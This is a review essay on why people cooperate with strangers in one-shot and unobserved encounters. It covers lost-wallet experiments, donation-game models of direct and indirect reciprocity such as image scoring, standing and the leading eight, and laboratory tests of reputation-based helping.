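# Reputation, trust and reciprocity as explanations of cooperation in one-shot and unobserved encounters

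## One-shot and unobserved encounters, and what reciprocity leaves unexplained

In biology and economics, cooperation means giving something up so that someone else gains more than you lose. Much of it is easy to explain. Relatives share genes, neighbours who lend tools can borrow them back, and a shopkeeper who gives honest change will see the customer again. But people also help strangers they will never meet again, often when nobody seems to be watching. *Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) gives the examples of giving up a seat on a crowded bus and helping a parent carry a pram down a flight of stairs. An encounter is *one-shot* if the two parties meet only once. It is *unobserved* if nobody who could later reward or punish a person learns what that person did. Game theorists, evolutionary biologists and philosophers disagree about why people cooperate under these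 conditions. One proposal is that people's conduct reveals lasting habits, that others learn of these habits, and that it is worth having other people's trust.

Lost wallets are a good test of cooperation in one-shot encounters. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 of them at banks, museums, post offices, hotels and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant told the employee at the counter that they had found the wallet in the street and were in a hurry, then left without giving contact details. Each wallet was a transparent card case with a grocery list, a key and the owner's business cards, and some also held cash worth $13.45. Employees emailed the owner for 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also used wallets holding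 $94.15. The rate in those countries was 46% with no money, 61% with the small sum and 72% with the large one.

An employee who kept a wallet ran little risk, since the owner did not know where it was. The researchers found that bystanders, security cameras and differences between American states' lost-property laws could not account for the effect of the money. This is evidence against fear of detection as the reason fuller wallets were returned more often. Employees at a hotel reception were still not completely unobserved, because colleagues might ask about the wallet and the research assistant might come back. Real encounters with strangers tend to be like this, nearly one-shot and nearly unobserved. To find out how much the remaining chance of being observed or meeting again contributes to cooperation, a theorist has to remove it.

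### The donation game

The simplest model that does so is the donation game. Each of two players decides whether to pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. They choose at the same time, so neither can respond to the other. Let *b* be 3 and *c* be 1. One player's payoffs are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
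| **Player defects** | 3 | 0 |

In general, the four entries are *b* − *c*, −*c*, *b* and 0, the payoff matrix for cooperators and defectors in Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006). It is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which lone defection has the highest payoff (here 3), followed by mutual cooperation (2), mutual defection (0) and lone cooperation (−1).

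Defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the partner does. It earns 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. The difference is 1 in both cases because the defector saves the cost of cooperating. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* − 1 on average and defecting earns 3*p*, so even a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate does better by defecting. Two players who both reason this way earn nothing, when they could have earned 2 each.

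### Direct reciprocity and its limit

The standard way to avoid this result is to repeat the game. *Direct reciprocity*, which the biologist Robert Trivers brought into evolutionary theory in 1971, means helping someone because that person may later help in return. Suppose that after every round the same two players meet again with probability *w*, so that an encounter lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. Suppose also that one player follows tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

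A partner who also plays tit-for-tat earns 2 in every round, or 2/(1 − *w*) in total. A partner who always defects earns 3 in the first round and nothing after that, because tit-for-tat stops giving. Cooperating earns more when 2/(1 − *w*) > 3, or *w* > 1/3. With an even chance of another round, for example, the average encounter lasts two rounds, so the reciprocator earns 4 and the defector earns 3. The same steps give the general condition that *w* must exceed *c*/*b*.

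Even where the condition holds, it shows only that reciprocators can persist once they are common. A lone reciprocator among defectors loses 1 in the first round and gets nothing back, so a population of defectors is stable too. The players must also be uncertain when the relationship will end. If both know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first.

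People do not follow that argument very far, but they do consider the future. *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) reviews experiments in which subjects who knew the length of a fairly long game kept cooperating until three or four rounds before the end. When the end was uncertain, cooperation rose with the probability of another round, as the theory predicts.

In a one-shot encounter *w* is 0, so the condition fails for every positive cost, however large the benefit. With the numbers above, a player who meets a reciprocator gets 2 by reciprocating and 3 by defecting. Tit-for-tat gives people a reason to cooperate only because the other player can respond in a later round, and a one-shot encounter has no later round. Taken at face value, direct reciprocity therefore cannot explain why anyone would email the owner of a lost wallet.

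### Four missing audiences

*Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, a working paper by Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, begins with the statement that "Game theory is about strangers, with no shared history." The word "strangers" can cover four separate conditions, each of which removes a different reason for behaving well. For example, a woman who tips in a restaurant in a town she will not revisit will never need the waiter again, but he can see her face, and her companions can see what she leaves on the table.

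**No second meeting.** This sets *w* to 0 and removes direct reciprocity. It does nothing about anybody else who might hear of the act.

*Anonymous* here means that the partner cannot identify the player, and so cannot recognise the player later, complain about them by name, or thank them. Anonymity is separate from repetition, because two people who know each other only as numbers on a screen can still repay each other's moves for as long as the game lasts. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas in *Onymity promotes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, pairs who could identify each other cooperated more often and had higher median earnings per round than anonymous pairs.

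**If no third party learns of the act**, there can be no indirect reciprocity, in which people who hear of a good deed become readier to help the person who did it. Nor can the helper hope that onlookers will pick them as a partner, friend or employee. This condition is harder to meet than it looks because, as Raihani and Bshary point out, gossip can carry news of an act to people who were nowhere near it. A partner who knows the player's name can spread such news, so experimenters who want to exclude third parties usually have to hide the player's name from the partner as well.

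People in a laboratory may want the researcher to think well of them, or may worry that a greedy choice will keep them from being invited to the next paid session. Anonymity between players does not remove these motives, so subjects are not strictly unobserved if the researcher knows who made each choice. *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and Smith, 1999) describes a "double blind" procedure that does remove them. In its dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with a counterpart who has no say. The two sit in separate rooms, and neither the other subjects nor the experimenter can work out who gave what. In the earlier working paper, offers were more self-regarding when only the decision maker could know the choice than in any other treatment.

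Even with all four conditions in place, players still know what they themselves did. Secrecy does not remove habits or a wish not to think of oneself as a thief. Setting up the conditions also does not guarantee that players believe they hold. A player who reads that the game will happen only once may doubt it, or may accept it and still feel as if they will meet their partner again.

### How much cooperation there is to explain

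*Women are slightly more cooperative than men* (Capraro, 2018) pooled 31 online studies of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with 7,322 residents of the United States. The software matched players anonymously, and each player decided how much of a small endowment to transfer to the other, who received a multiple of it. Women cooperated at a rate of 49.7% and men at 45.2%, counting a partial transfer as partial cooperation. Everyone in the sample had first answered four questions correctly, including one about which choice would earn the player the most, so misunderstanding the game is a poor explanation of the result.

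The figure of a little under one half has two weaknesses as a measure of unobserved cooperation. The endowments ran from 10 to 50 cents, so cooperating cost players little. The players could also, in principle, be traced. They would not meet again and their partners could not identify them, but Capraro checked their account numbers and IP addresses to remove repeat players.

Cooperation persists at somewhat higher stakes. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024), Gächter, Lee and colleagues had 1,609 online workers each play one of eight games with different payoffs, for average earnings of about three dollars. Between 47% and 64% cooperated, depending on the game. Players who cared only about their own money would have defected in every game, but cooperation was more common where mutual cooperation offered a larger gain over mutual defection.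 Cooperation also varied between groups of players. When the same researchers had people play all eight games, between 28% and 49% of British university students cooperated, compared with 40% to 60% of the online workers.

### Reputation, trust and trustworthiness

Several of the explanations for these numbers depend on three words that everyday speech uses loosely. *Trust* is accepting a risk that depends on how another person will act. *Trustworthiness* is the tendency not to exploit such trust. *Reputation* is what other people believe about someone's likely conduct, based on observation, records or gossip. A landlady who lets a room without a deposit trusts her lodger. The lodger who leaves the room in good order is trustworthy, and what the neighbours expect of him is his reputation. Reputation and trustworthiness can differ, since a newly arrived lodger may be trustworthy but have no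 reputation, and a swindler relies on having a good one.

People who trust others more also tend to cooperate more, even when they have nothing to gain by cooperating. Balliet and Van Lange combined 212 estimates of the relation between trust and cooperation in situations where private and collective interests conflict. The relation was positive, and they found no difference between one-shot and repeated interactions. Gächter and colleagues found the same pattern among people who played a single game. Players who put the chance of their partner cooperating ten points higher were almost six points more likely to cooperate themselves.

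This is odd, because *p* does not affect which choice earns more in the donation game. Perhaps trusting people want to match a partner who cooperates, which is already a motive beyond money. Or perhaps people who have decided to cooperate assume that others are like them, so the belief follows the choice. A correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What people want, and why they came to want it

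A motive is what a person wants when acting. An evolutionary explanation accounts for why people came to want it, through genes or customs that spread because they were advantageous. Biologists call the first a proximate explanation and the second an ultimate one. For example, people eat cake because it tastes good, and it tastes good because sweet food was scarce and worth having for most of human history. People can act on the taste without thinking about why they have it.

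The wallet experiment is mostly evidence about motives. In the three countries with the larger sums, Cohn and colleagues also tried wallets with money but no key. Wallets with a key were 9.2 percentage points more likely to be returned, which suggests concern for the owner, since a key is valuable to its owner but not to the finder. In surveys, people said that the more money a wallet held, the more keeping it would feel like stealing. Neither finding explains why people came to care whether strangers get their belongings back. Models of direct reciprocity, by contrast, show only which strategies could last in a given environment and, as Rossetti and Hilbe note, leave out the emotions people feel when they decide.

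Much of the dispute over strong reciprocity, a preference for cooperating with cooperators and punishing cheats even when doing so leaves one worse off overall, comes from confusing the two levels of explanation. Critics accuse its advocates of presenting a motive as if it were an evolutionary explanation. Defenders reply that the levels are less distinct than the critics suppose. Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, thinks that both sides have misrepresented the advocates.

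The distinction also determines what can count as evidence about reputation. If a man returns a wallet without thinking about his good name, that refutes the view that he was calculating the benefit to his reputation, but not the view that honest feelings spread because honest people prospered.

Four explanations are in contention:

- **Reputation:** conduct reveals a lasting disposition, others come to know of it, and the trust they extend is worth more than the occasional gain from cheating unseen.
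- **Misapplied reciprocity:** human psychology treats a first meeting as the start of a long relationship, because, as the paper *Super-additive cooperation* puts the claim, needless good behaviour was a cheap error for our ancestors and a damaged reputation an expensive one.
- **Habit:** people bring to the single encounter the routines that serve them well in daily life, without working out afresh whether they pay.
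- **Preference:** people want to treat a stranger decently, or to cooperate with those who cooperate, and accept the cost.

Preference explains a person's motives, and misapplied reciprocity largely explains where the behavior came from, so both explanations could be true of the same act. An act that nobody learns of cannot affect a person's reputation, so reputation can explain unobserved honesty only if something ties a person's private conduct to the conduct that other people see.

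## Indirect reciprocity: how a record of past acts can repay helping strangers

Unlike direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity might explain help between people who will never meet again, because the return for a good deed comes from third parties who have heard of it.

The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term "indirect reciprocity" and developed the idea in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987). He thought that members of a human group continually assess one another, so any of them may reward a good deed, and that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity. In his view, the process begins with direct reciprocity, when onlookers see how someone treats a partner and learn how that person might treat them.

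Alexander did not say exactly how the mechanism works. An early model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson arranged people in a ring, in which each helps the next until the help comes back round to the first. Cooperation was likely only if the rings were small, closed and long-lasting, conditions that a city full of strangers does not meet. Gratitude is not enough either. *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) models people who pass on help because they have received some. In a large population made up only of these people and defectors, the defectors took over, because the grateful helped defectors as readily as they helped each other. Cooperators therefore need some way to tell defectors from other cooperators.

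### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, recorded each player's past acts as a score. Players meet in random pairs for a donation game, in which one player, the donor, chooses whether to help the other, the recipient. Everyone starts at zero. Helping raises the donor's score by one point and refusing lowers it by one, while the recipient's score does not change. Each player has a threshold and helps only those whose score reaches it, so a player with a threshold of −5 helps practically everybody and one with a threshold of +6 helps nobody.

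In one simulation, 100 players had 125 meetings per generation. Each player took part in two or three meetings on average and almost never met the same partner again, so there was almost no chance to repay help directly. Each act of help gave the recipient ten times what the helper gave up, and players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The population began with a random mixture of thresholds, but cooperation spread. After 166 generations every player had a threshold of zero, meaning that they helped anyone who had helped others at least as often as refused.

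Nowak and Sigmund also tried players who looked after their own score but ignored their partner's. Cooperation stayed below 0.1%, since a good reputation benefits its owner only if other people treat them better because of it.

### How well people must know one another

A donor will not always know the recipient's score, so let *q* be the probability that they do. To keep the algebra short, suppose there are only two scores, good for players who helped on their last turn as donor and bad for players who refused. A *discriminator* helps recipients whose score is good or unknown.

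Imagine a player surrounded by discriminators who has to decide whether to help. Refusing saves *c* now, but it leaves the player with a bad score until their next turn as donor. In the meantime, whenever the player is a recipient, the donor knows about the refusal with probability *q* and withholds *b*. Each such turn therefore costs the refuser *qb* on average. If the player can expect one turn as recipient before the next turn as donor, helping pays when *qb* > *c*, or

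*q* > *c*/*b*.

Suppose a donor gives up 1 to provide a benefit of 3. Helping is better than refusing only if donors know more than a third of the records. If they know half, a donor who refuses saves 1 but loses 1.5 in later help on average. If they know a quarter, the donor loses only 0.75, so refusing is better.

The player may also stop playing before the good name has paid off. Let *w* now be the probability that there is another round with anybody, and suppose that a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in it. Write *E* for the number of turns as recipient that a player can expect before the next turn as donor. Another round comes with probability *w*. Half the time it is a turn as recipient, after which the player is back in the same position, and otherwise it is a turn as donor and the count stops. So *E* = (*w*/2)(1 + *E*), which gives *E* = *w*/(2 − *w*). This is always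 below one (with an average of two rounds, it is only a third), and helping pays when *qb* × *w*/(2 − *w*) exceeds *c*. Since the average number of rounds is 1/(1 − *w*), Nowak and Sigmund could restate the condition as a minimum number of rounds, (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, it works out as follows:

| Chance that the donor knows the record | Average number of rounds must exceed |
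|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 2.6 |
| 1/2 | 5 |
| 2/5 | 11 |
| 1/3 or less | no number is enough |

The condition has the same form as the one for direct reciprocity, with the chance of knowing a stranger's record in place of the chance of meeting again. Nowak and Sigmund compare it to Hamilton's rule, under which helping a relative can evolve if the degree of relatedness exceeds *c*/*b*. Impatience makes the condition harder to meet. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies players who learn from their own earnings and value a future payoff at a fraction *γ* of a present one. For these players, *γq* must exceed *c*/*b*.

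As with tit-for-tat, the condition applies when the strategy is already common. Below a certain share of discriminators, defectors win. Cooperation is also harder to sustain in large groups. When Nowak and Sigmund let about ten random onlookers see each meeting, players with cooperative thresholds made up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

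### Why image scoring gives no reason to refuse a cheat

The derivation assumed that the other players refuse people with a bad score, but it is not clear why they would. Suppose Ann, who has a good score, is the donor and meets Ben, who refused to help the last person he met. If Ann refuses him, her own score turns bad, because image scoring counts any refusal, no matter who is refused. If the benefit is 3, the cost is 1, everybody knows everybody's score and Ann has one turn as recipient to come, refusing Ben saves her 1 and loses her 3, so she does better to help him.

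The incentive to help the deserving is also an incentive to help the undeserving. If Ann and others like her help everyone, Ben can refuse to help and still be helped. Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations, where new strategies appeared from time to time, went through endless cycles in which discriminators displaced defectors, and then indiscriminate helpers spread among the discriminators by chance, since the two do equally well when nobody cheats. The indiscriminate helpers then allowed defectors to spread again. Cooperative populations lasted much longer without indiscriminate helpers.

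A single mistake can also start a chain of refusals among people who are all following the rule. Suppose Ann means to help Ben but fails. The next donor refuses her and becomes bad for doing so, and the donor after that refuses this donor in turn. As *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts, theorists after Nowak and Sigmund concluded that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once people sometimes fail to give the help they intended. Geng and colleagues' condition for image scoring does not contradict this, because their players always refused bad recipients and only had to learn how to treat good ones.

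### Standing and the leading eight

The natural fix is to consider whom a person refused to help. The economist Robert Sugden described such a rule in 1986, twelve years before image scoring. Under his rule, everybody starts in good standing, and a person loses it by refusing to help someone in good standing, but not by refusing someone who has lost it.

Here is the same refusal under both rules, again with a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and everybody informed. Dora starts in good standing with everyone.

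| Event | Image scoring | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Ben refuses Dora | Ben becomes bad | Ben becomes bad |
| Ann refuses Ben | Ann becomes bad | Ann stays good |
| Cara then meets Ann | Cara refuses, and becomes bad herself | Cara helps, and stays good |
| Ann's result from refusing Ben | Saves 1, loses 3 | Saves 1, loses nothing |

Under the standing rule, Ann has a reason to refuse Ben, so Ben has a reason to help Dora. But the rule requires more information, because Cara has to know both what Ann did and what people thought of Ben at the time.

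Theorists sort assessment rules by how much an observer has to know, using a scheme from the economist Michihiro Kandori. A *first-order* rule, such as image scoring, uses only the act. A *second-order* rule also uses the recipient's reputation, and a *third-order* rule adds the donor's existing reputation. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all the rules up to the third order. An observer may have to judge eight situations (two acts, two donor reputations and two recipient reputations), so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to label them good or bad. A player's own strategy covers four situations, since the player and the partner can each be good or bad, which makes 16 strategies. Of the 4,096 combinations, only eight, now called the *leading eight*, kept cooperation high and resisted every other strategy.

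All eight rules assign the same reputation in five of the eight situations. Helping a good person earns a good reputation and refusing a good person earns a bad one, whatever the donor's previous reputation, and a good person who refuses a bad one stays good. The other three situations all involve a bad recipient, and each can be judged either way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. For example, helping a bad person earns a good reputation under *simple standing* and a bad one under *stern judging*.

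### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees on each person's reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes this as a central authority that notes each act and assigns a good or bad reputation. Theorists still often make this assumption. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) work out which rules stay stable when people make mistakes. These rules include the leading eight, but the result holds for public reputations, an assumption the three researchers call a strong idealization.

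When reputations are not public, one mistake can divide opinion about several people. Suppose everyone follows stern judging. Ben helps Dora, but Ann misreads what happened and thinks he refused. Ann now believes Ben is bad, while everyone else believes he is good. When Ann next meets Ben, she refuses to help him, as the rule requires. The others judge Ann bad for refusing a good person, so Cara later refuses to help Ann. The others approve of Cara, but Ann, who believes she herself is good, judges Cara bad. Everyone has applied the same rule, yet they now disagree about Ben, Ann and Cara, and each of their later meetings can cause further disagreement.

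Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated this process for each of the leading eight. Their players observed most meetings and misread one in twenty. Under stern judging, opinions eventually became random, so players could no longer tell a cooperator from a defector. Under another of the eight, players came to think badly of everyone.

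Next, they let players imitate whoever was earning more, in populations of 50 with a benefit five times the cost. Each rule competed against players who always helped and players who always refused. Four of the eight rules, including simple standing and stern judging, were in use less than 1% of the time. Two others were in use 30% and 24% of the time, in cycles that defectors dominated. Another was in use half the time, but only because its followers helped no one. Only *consistent standing* did well, and it was in use 89% of the time. Like stern judging, it counts helping a cheat as bad, but it also requires a person in bad standing to help another in bad standing. Even where it was common, cooperation rarely exceeded 65%.

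Simple standing failed for a different reason from stern judging. Under simple standing, a person with a bad name earns a good one by refusing to help someone else with a bad name. In a population full of defectors, defectors therefore keep earning good names by refusing each other, and followers of the rule help them. Under the four rules that share this feature, followers thought well of between 31% and 50% of the defectors. A mathematical analysis in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) shows that simple standing can be stable when opinions are private and subject to error, but stern judging cannot. These findings are compatible because simple standing can persist once nearly everyone uses it but has great difficulty spreading among defectors.

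Gossip is the most familiar of several possible repairs. If Ann asks Cara and Dora about Ben before she refuses him, she will probably learn that she misjudged him. The more people share their opinions, the closer those opinions come to a single public reputation. But people can lie, and defectors have good reason to. In simulations where players could fake their own reputation or slander others, cooperation survived under narrower conditions, and players began to ignore hearsay when it became unreliable.

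Another way to limit the effect of mistakes is to use graded scores. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) had players score each other and help anyone above a threshold. If Ann has a high opinion of Ben, misreading one of his acts lowers his score by a point, but she still helps him. Others therefore don't see her refuse someone in good standing, and the mistake doesn't spread. With such scores, four of the leading eight rules remained stable when information was private and unreliable.

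Communities can also publish a shared opinion, as online marketplaces do when they display a seller's ratings. Buyers then all see the same rating, whether or not it is accurate. Many cases fall between this and wholly private judgement, and Glynatsi and colleagues note that theorists can now treat public and private assessment within one framework.

### First-hand and second-hand knowledge in one model

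People usually know some partners from experience and others by repute, and a single model can contain both. Take a group of *n* players who meet in randomly drawn pairs. Everyone sees everyone else's dealings but misreads each with probability *ε*. Players who go only by their own experience can sustain cooperation if two players who have met will meet again with a probability of at least *c*/*b*. Players who give equal weight to what they have seen a partner do to others need a probability of only

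*c* / (*b* + (*n* − 2)[(1 − 2*ε*)*b* − *c*]).

With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1, fifty players and no misreading, this threshold is 1/99, compared with 1/3 for direct reciprocity. Besides the victim, 48 potential partners see a player cheat, so cooperation can last even if the same two people hardly ever meet again. The advantage shrinks as misreading increases. When onlookers misread a third of what they see, the expression in square brackets is zero and the two thresholds are equal. If they misread more than that, players do better to rely on their own experience.

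The same analysis qualifies the case against first-order rules. If players follow image scoring but sometimes forgive a refusal, they can set the probability of forgiveness so that the help a refuser expects to lose is worth exactly what the refusal saves. Ann then neither gains nor loses on balance by refusing Ben, and no alternative strategy, however complicated, earns more. This indifference makes the arrangement fragile. In simulations, cooperation based on second-hand knowledge dropped sharply when players often tried out new strategies, while cooperation based on first-hand experience was largely unaffected.

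### Communities that punish without knowing whom

Economists asked whether a community could deter cheating with no records at all. In 1992 Kandori showed that it can if the community is finite and its members are patient enough. Everybody cooperates until somebody cheats them, and from then on they cheat everyone they meet. Say Ann cheats Ben, who does not know who she is. In the next round Ann and Ben both cheat their new partners, and the round after that there may be four people cheating. The number can at most double each round, so in a town of 1,000 it takes at least ten rounds to reach everybody. Cooperation eventually collapses and Ann suffers with the rest, so if she cares enough about the future, she does not cheat in the first place.

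It is harder to explain why Ben would do his part. Cheating others speeds up a collapse that will hurt him too, so he may prefer to accept his loss and keep cooperating. Kandori's result therefore required the loss from cooperating with a cheat to be large enough. Glenn Ellison removed this requirement in 1994 by letting the community use a random signal that everyone can see to call off the punishment. The threat can then be just severe enough to make cooperating barely worthwhile in a healthy community, so someone who sees that the collapse has begun will prefer to cheat because there is less left to protect. Because the punishment ends, an occasional mistake need not ruin the community for good.

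Community enforcement thus works between anonymous partners without gossip or records, but only if victims notice that they were cheated. A man who loses his wallet and never learns that someone found it won't react. Punishment also spreads slowly in a large population, and it harms innocent people.

Later economists asked how little a record could contain and still let people punish only the guilty. Standing requires a lot of information, because to judge Ann's refusal an observer must know Ben's reputation, which depended on the reputation of the person Ben refused, and so on. In *Indirect reciprocity with simple records* (2020), Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky considered records that list only a person's own acts. They found that such records can support cooperation if people tolerate some defections before they stop cooperating with someone, and if the game contains a motive to coordinate,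 meaning that a person gains less by defecting against a cooperator than against another defector. The donation game has no such motive, since refusing saves *c* in either case, so whether a simple record is enough depends partly on the kind of encounter.

### What happens when information goes missing

The condition *q* > *c*/*b* suggests that cooperation weakens steadily as people know less about each other. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, found that the effect depends on which information is missing. If observers see only one act in four, and a person's reputation stays the same until the next act they see, helping is a quarter as likely to improve the donor's reputation, but each reputation lasts four times as long. With a benefit of 3, the help is worth ¼ × 4 × 3 = 3, the same as if observers saw every act, so the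 conditions for cooperation do not change.

Missing records are more harmful when the donor cannot find out the recipient's reputation at all. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, had studied the case in which onlookers may also lack this information. In Kim and Murase's version, both the donor and the onlookers treat such a recipient as unknown, and cooperation requires helping unknown people as well as good ones. If the recipient's reputation is available with probability *q*, someone with a bad reputation loses *b* only in that fraction of meetings. The gain from helping is then *qb*, and the condition *q* > *c*/*b* applies again.

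Punishment can make up for some of the loss. In Kim and Murase's model, donors can give up some of their own payoff to reduce a bad recipient's, instead of merely withholding help. If the punishment takes away 3, a bad reputation lowers its holder's payoff by 6 in each meeting where it is known (3 from the lost help and 3 from the punishment). By the same arithmetic, the threshold falls from one third to one sixth. Donors must want to punish, so observers have to think badly of anyone who merely refuses to help a known cheat. When almost everyone in the population is good, punishment is rare and hardly lowers the average payoff.

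The cancellation in the first case assumes long lives and public reputations. It does not conflict with Nowak and Sigmund's finding that a fixed number of onlookers is less effective in larger groups, because their players had few meetings and did not all know the same things. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021), whose players hold private and graded opinions, comes closer to Kim and Murase. In that model, seeing fewer acts mainly slows how quickly opinions settle. The cancellation also depends on the donor not knowing which acts observers will see, since a donor who could identify the unseen three in four would help only when seen.

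### Groups, and judging others by the standard one follows

Much cooperation involves more than two people, so a person may face good and bad partners at once. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, modelled three people who each decide whether to put 1 into a pot. The pot grows by some factor and the three share it equally, regardless of who contributed. If the pot doubles, a contributor gets back only two thirds of their own contribution, so each person is better off holding back, even though every contribution benefits the group.

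When contributions to the pot were doubled, 656 pairs of assessment rule and strategy kept some cooperation stable. With a multiplier of 1.1, only 128 did. These all follow the maxim "all good, help; one bad, halt": contribute if both partners are good, and hold back if exactly one of them is bad. This is harsh, since the good partner loses as well, but it works because it stops free riders from spreading while they are still rare. Under twelve of the 128 pairs, a community could also settle into a state where almost everyone has a bad name. People with bad names find it hard to recover when there are few good partners to help, so a community that has sunk below a tipping point stays there.

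Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, asked why some rules succeed and others fail. They studied two-player games and paired every rule that uses both players' acts and reputations with every strategy, which makes 1,048,576 combinations. They tested each combination in prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and snowdrift games. In a *stag hunt*, each player does best to match the other. In a *snowdrift game*, a player whose partner defects does better to cooperate, as when two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each would rather shovel alone than stay there.

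A group of 1,024 combinations stood out clearly as both cooperative and stable. In each, people in good standing help the good and refuse the bad, and observers approve of exactly those who act as the strategy prescribes. Peña and colleagues call this property consistency. Image scoring lacks it because its followers refuse to help cheats and then think badly of one another for refusing. Of the leading eight, only stern judging and consistent standing have it.

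Just 256 of the combinations were stable in all three kinds of game when mistakes were very rare. In these, a person in bad standing helps whoever comes next, which quickly restores their good name. Consistent standing is the only one of the leading eight among them. It also did best in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, where opinions were private and errors common. This agreement is encouraging because the tests were so different. However, Peña and colleagues assumed public reputations, so their result does not show that consistency can prevent opinions from diverging.

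### What the models require

In models based on reputation, cooperation depends on people having a fair chance of learning what a person did and treating that person better or worse because of it. Their opinions must agree well enough that punishing a cheat is not mistaken for cheating. The future must also be long enough, and help valuable enough to the recipient relative to what the helper gives up, for a good reputation to be worth earning. Most models give everyone the same rule for judging others from the start, but *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* notes that people's rules vary in experiments. Community enforcement can work without reputations, but a victim must still find out about the cheating.

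*Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* observes that many of the models assume everyone learns the outcome of each encounter. Others let *q* fall below one, so an act may not become known. None of them gives a player a reason to help in secret, because an act that nobody learns of changes no record, and the expected return *qb* is then zero however large the benefit. Indirect reciprocity can therefore explain why people help strangers when others are watching or might hear about it, but the models alone do not explain unobserved cooperation.

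## What people do when their record can be seen

Models of indirect reciprocity assume that people favour those with a good record and try to keep a good record themselves. Experimenters have tested both assumptions by having groups play the models' donation game for money. The donor sees how the recipient behaved as a donor in earlier rounds, then decides whether to help. Partners keep changing and stay anonymous, which rules out direct reciprocity.

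### Rewarding a good record

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, ran the first experiment of this kind, with 79 people in groups of nine or ten. Each player had six chances to donate, and a public display showed everyone's image score. Recipients who got money had higher scores, relative to the rest of their group at the time, than those who got nothing.

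Russell and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation through Image Scoring*, repeated the experiment with 60 people in London. A donor could give up 50 pence so that the recipient got £2. On average, the people a donor helped had scores 0.92 points above the group's mean, and the people a donor refused were 0.46 points below it. But donors often refused recipients with high scores and helped recipients with low ones. In a different statistical model, the effect appeared only when the researchers left out the eleven players who always gave or always refused. They also counted nine earlier experiments with the same basic game, and a good record attracted help in all of them, though Wedekind or Milinski was a co-author on five.

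In the London game, players who gave more often ended with less money, and a player's final reputation score had no clear relation to their earnings. Russell and colleagues attribute this to the game lasting only 12 rounds. That fits the models, in which a good reputation benefits its owner only if they can expect enough later turns as recipient.

Seinen and Schram (2006), in *Social status and group norms*, showed donors the recipient's last six decisions and varied how much the help was worth. Many donors took this record into account, and many also considered their own. Over time, the groups developed different standards for how good a record had to be to deserve help.

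Results like these are hard to interpret because two different motives lead to the same act when every player has a visible score. Suppose Ann helps Ben, who has a good record. She may want to reward him, or she may want the next donor to see that she helped.

### Donors with and without a public score

Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated these two motives by giving only half of the players a visible score at any time. The 80 subjects, all students in Zurich, were split into five sessions of 16, and each session lasted 80 rounds. Helping cost the donor 6 points and gave the recipient 15, and each point was worth 0.1 Swiss francs.

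Half of the players in each session had a public score for the first 40 rounds and the other half for the last 40, and everybody knew this from the start. A public score gave the number of times a player had helped in their last five turns as donor. If the recipient's score was private, the donor learned only that it was private. Donors with a private score could therefore reward or punish a recipient's past conduct, but they gained nothing by doing so, because no later donor would see what they had done. Helping rates were as follows:

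| | Recipient's score public | Recipient's score private |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor's score public** | 74% | 69% |
| **Donor's score private** | 37% | 32% |

Donors helped about twice as often when their own score was public, whoever the recipient was. But donors with a private score still rewarded good records. They never helped a recipient who had helped only once in five turns, and their helping rate rose steadily with the recipient's score. Engelmann and Fischbacher call this *pure indirect reciprocity*, which means rewarding people for treating others well without gaining any reputation from it.

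The last rounds are the best evidence that many players were calculating. In a working paper with the same title, Engelmann and Fischbacher (2004) report that players with a public score helped 74% of the time over the first 40 rounds, but only 33% and 29% of the time in rounds 39 and 40, when that score was about to become worthless. Players with a private score, who had no public reputation to lose, helped 25% and 35% of the time in those two rounds, close to their average of 38%.

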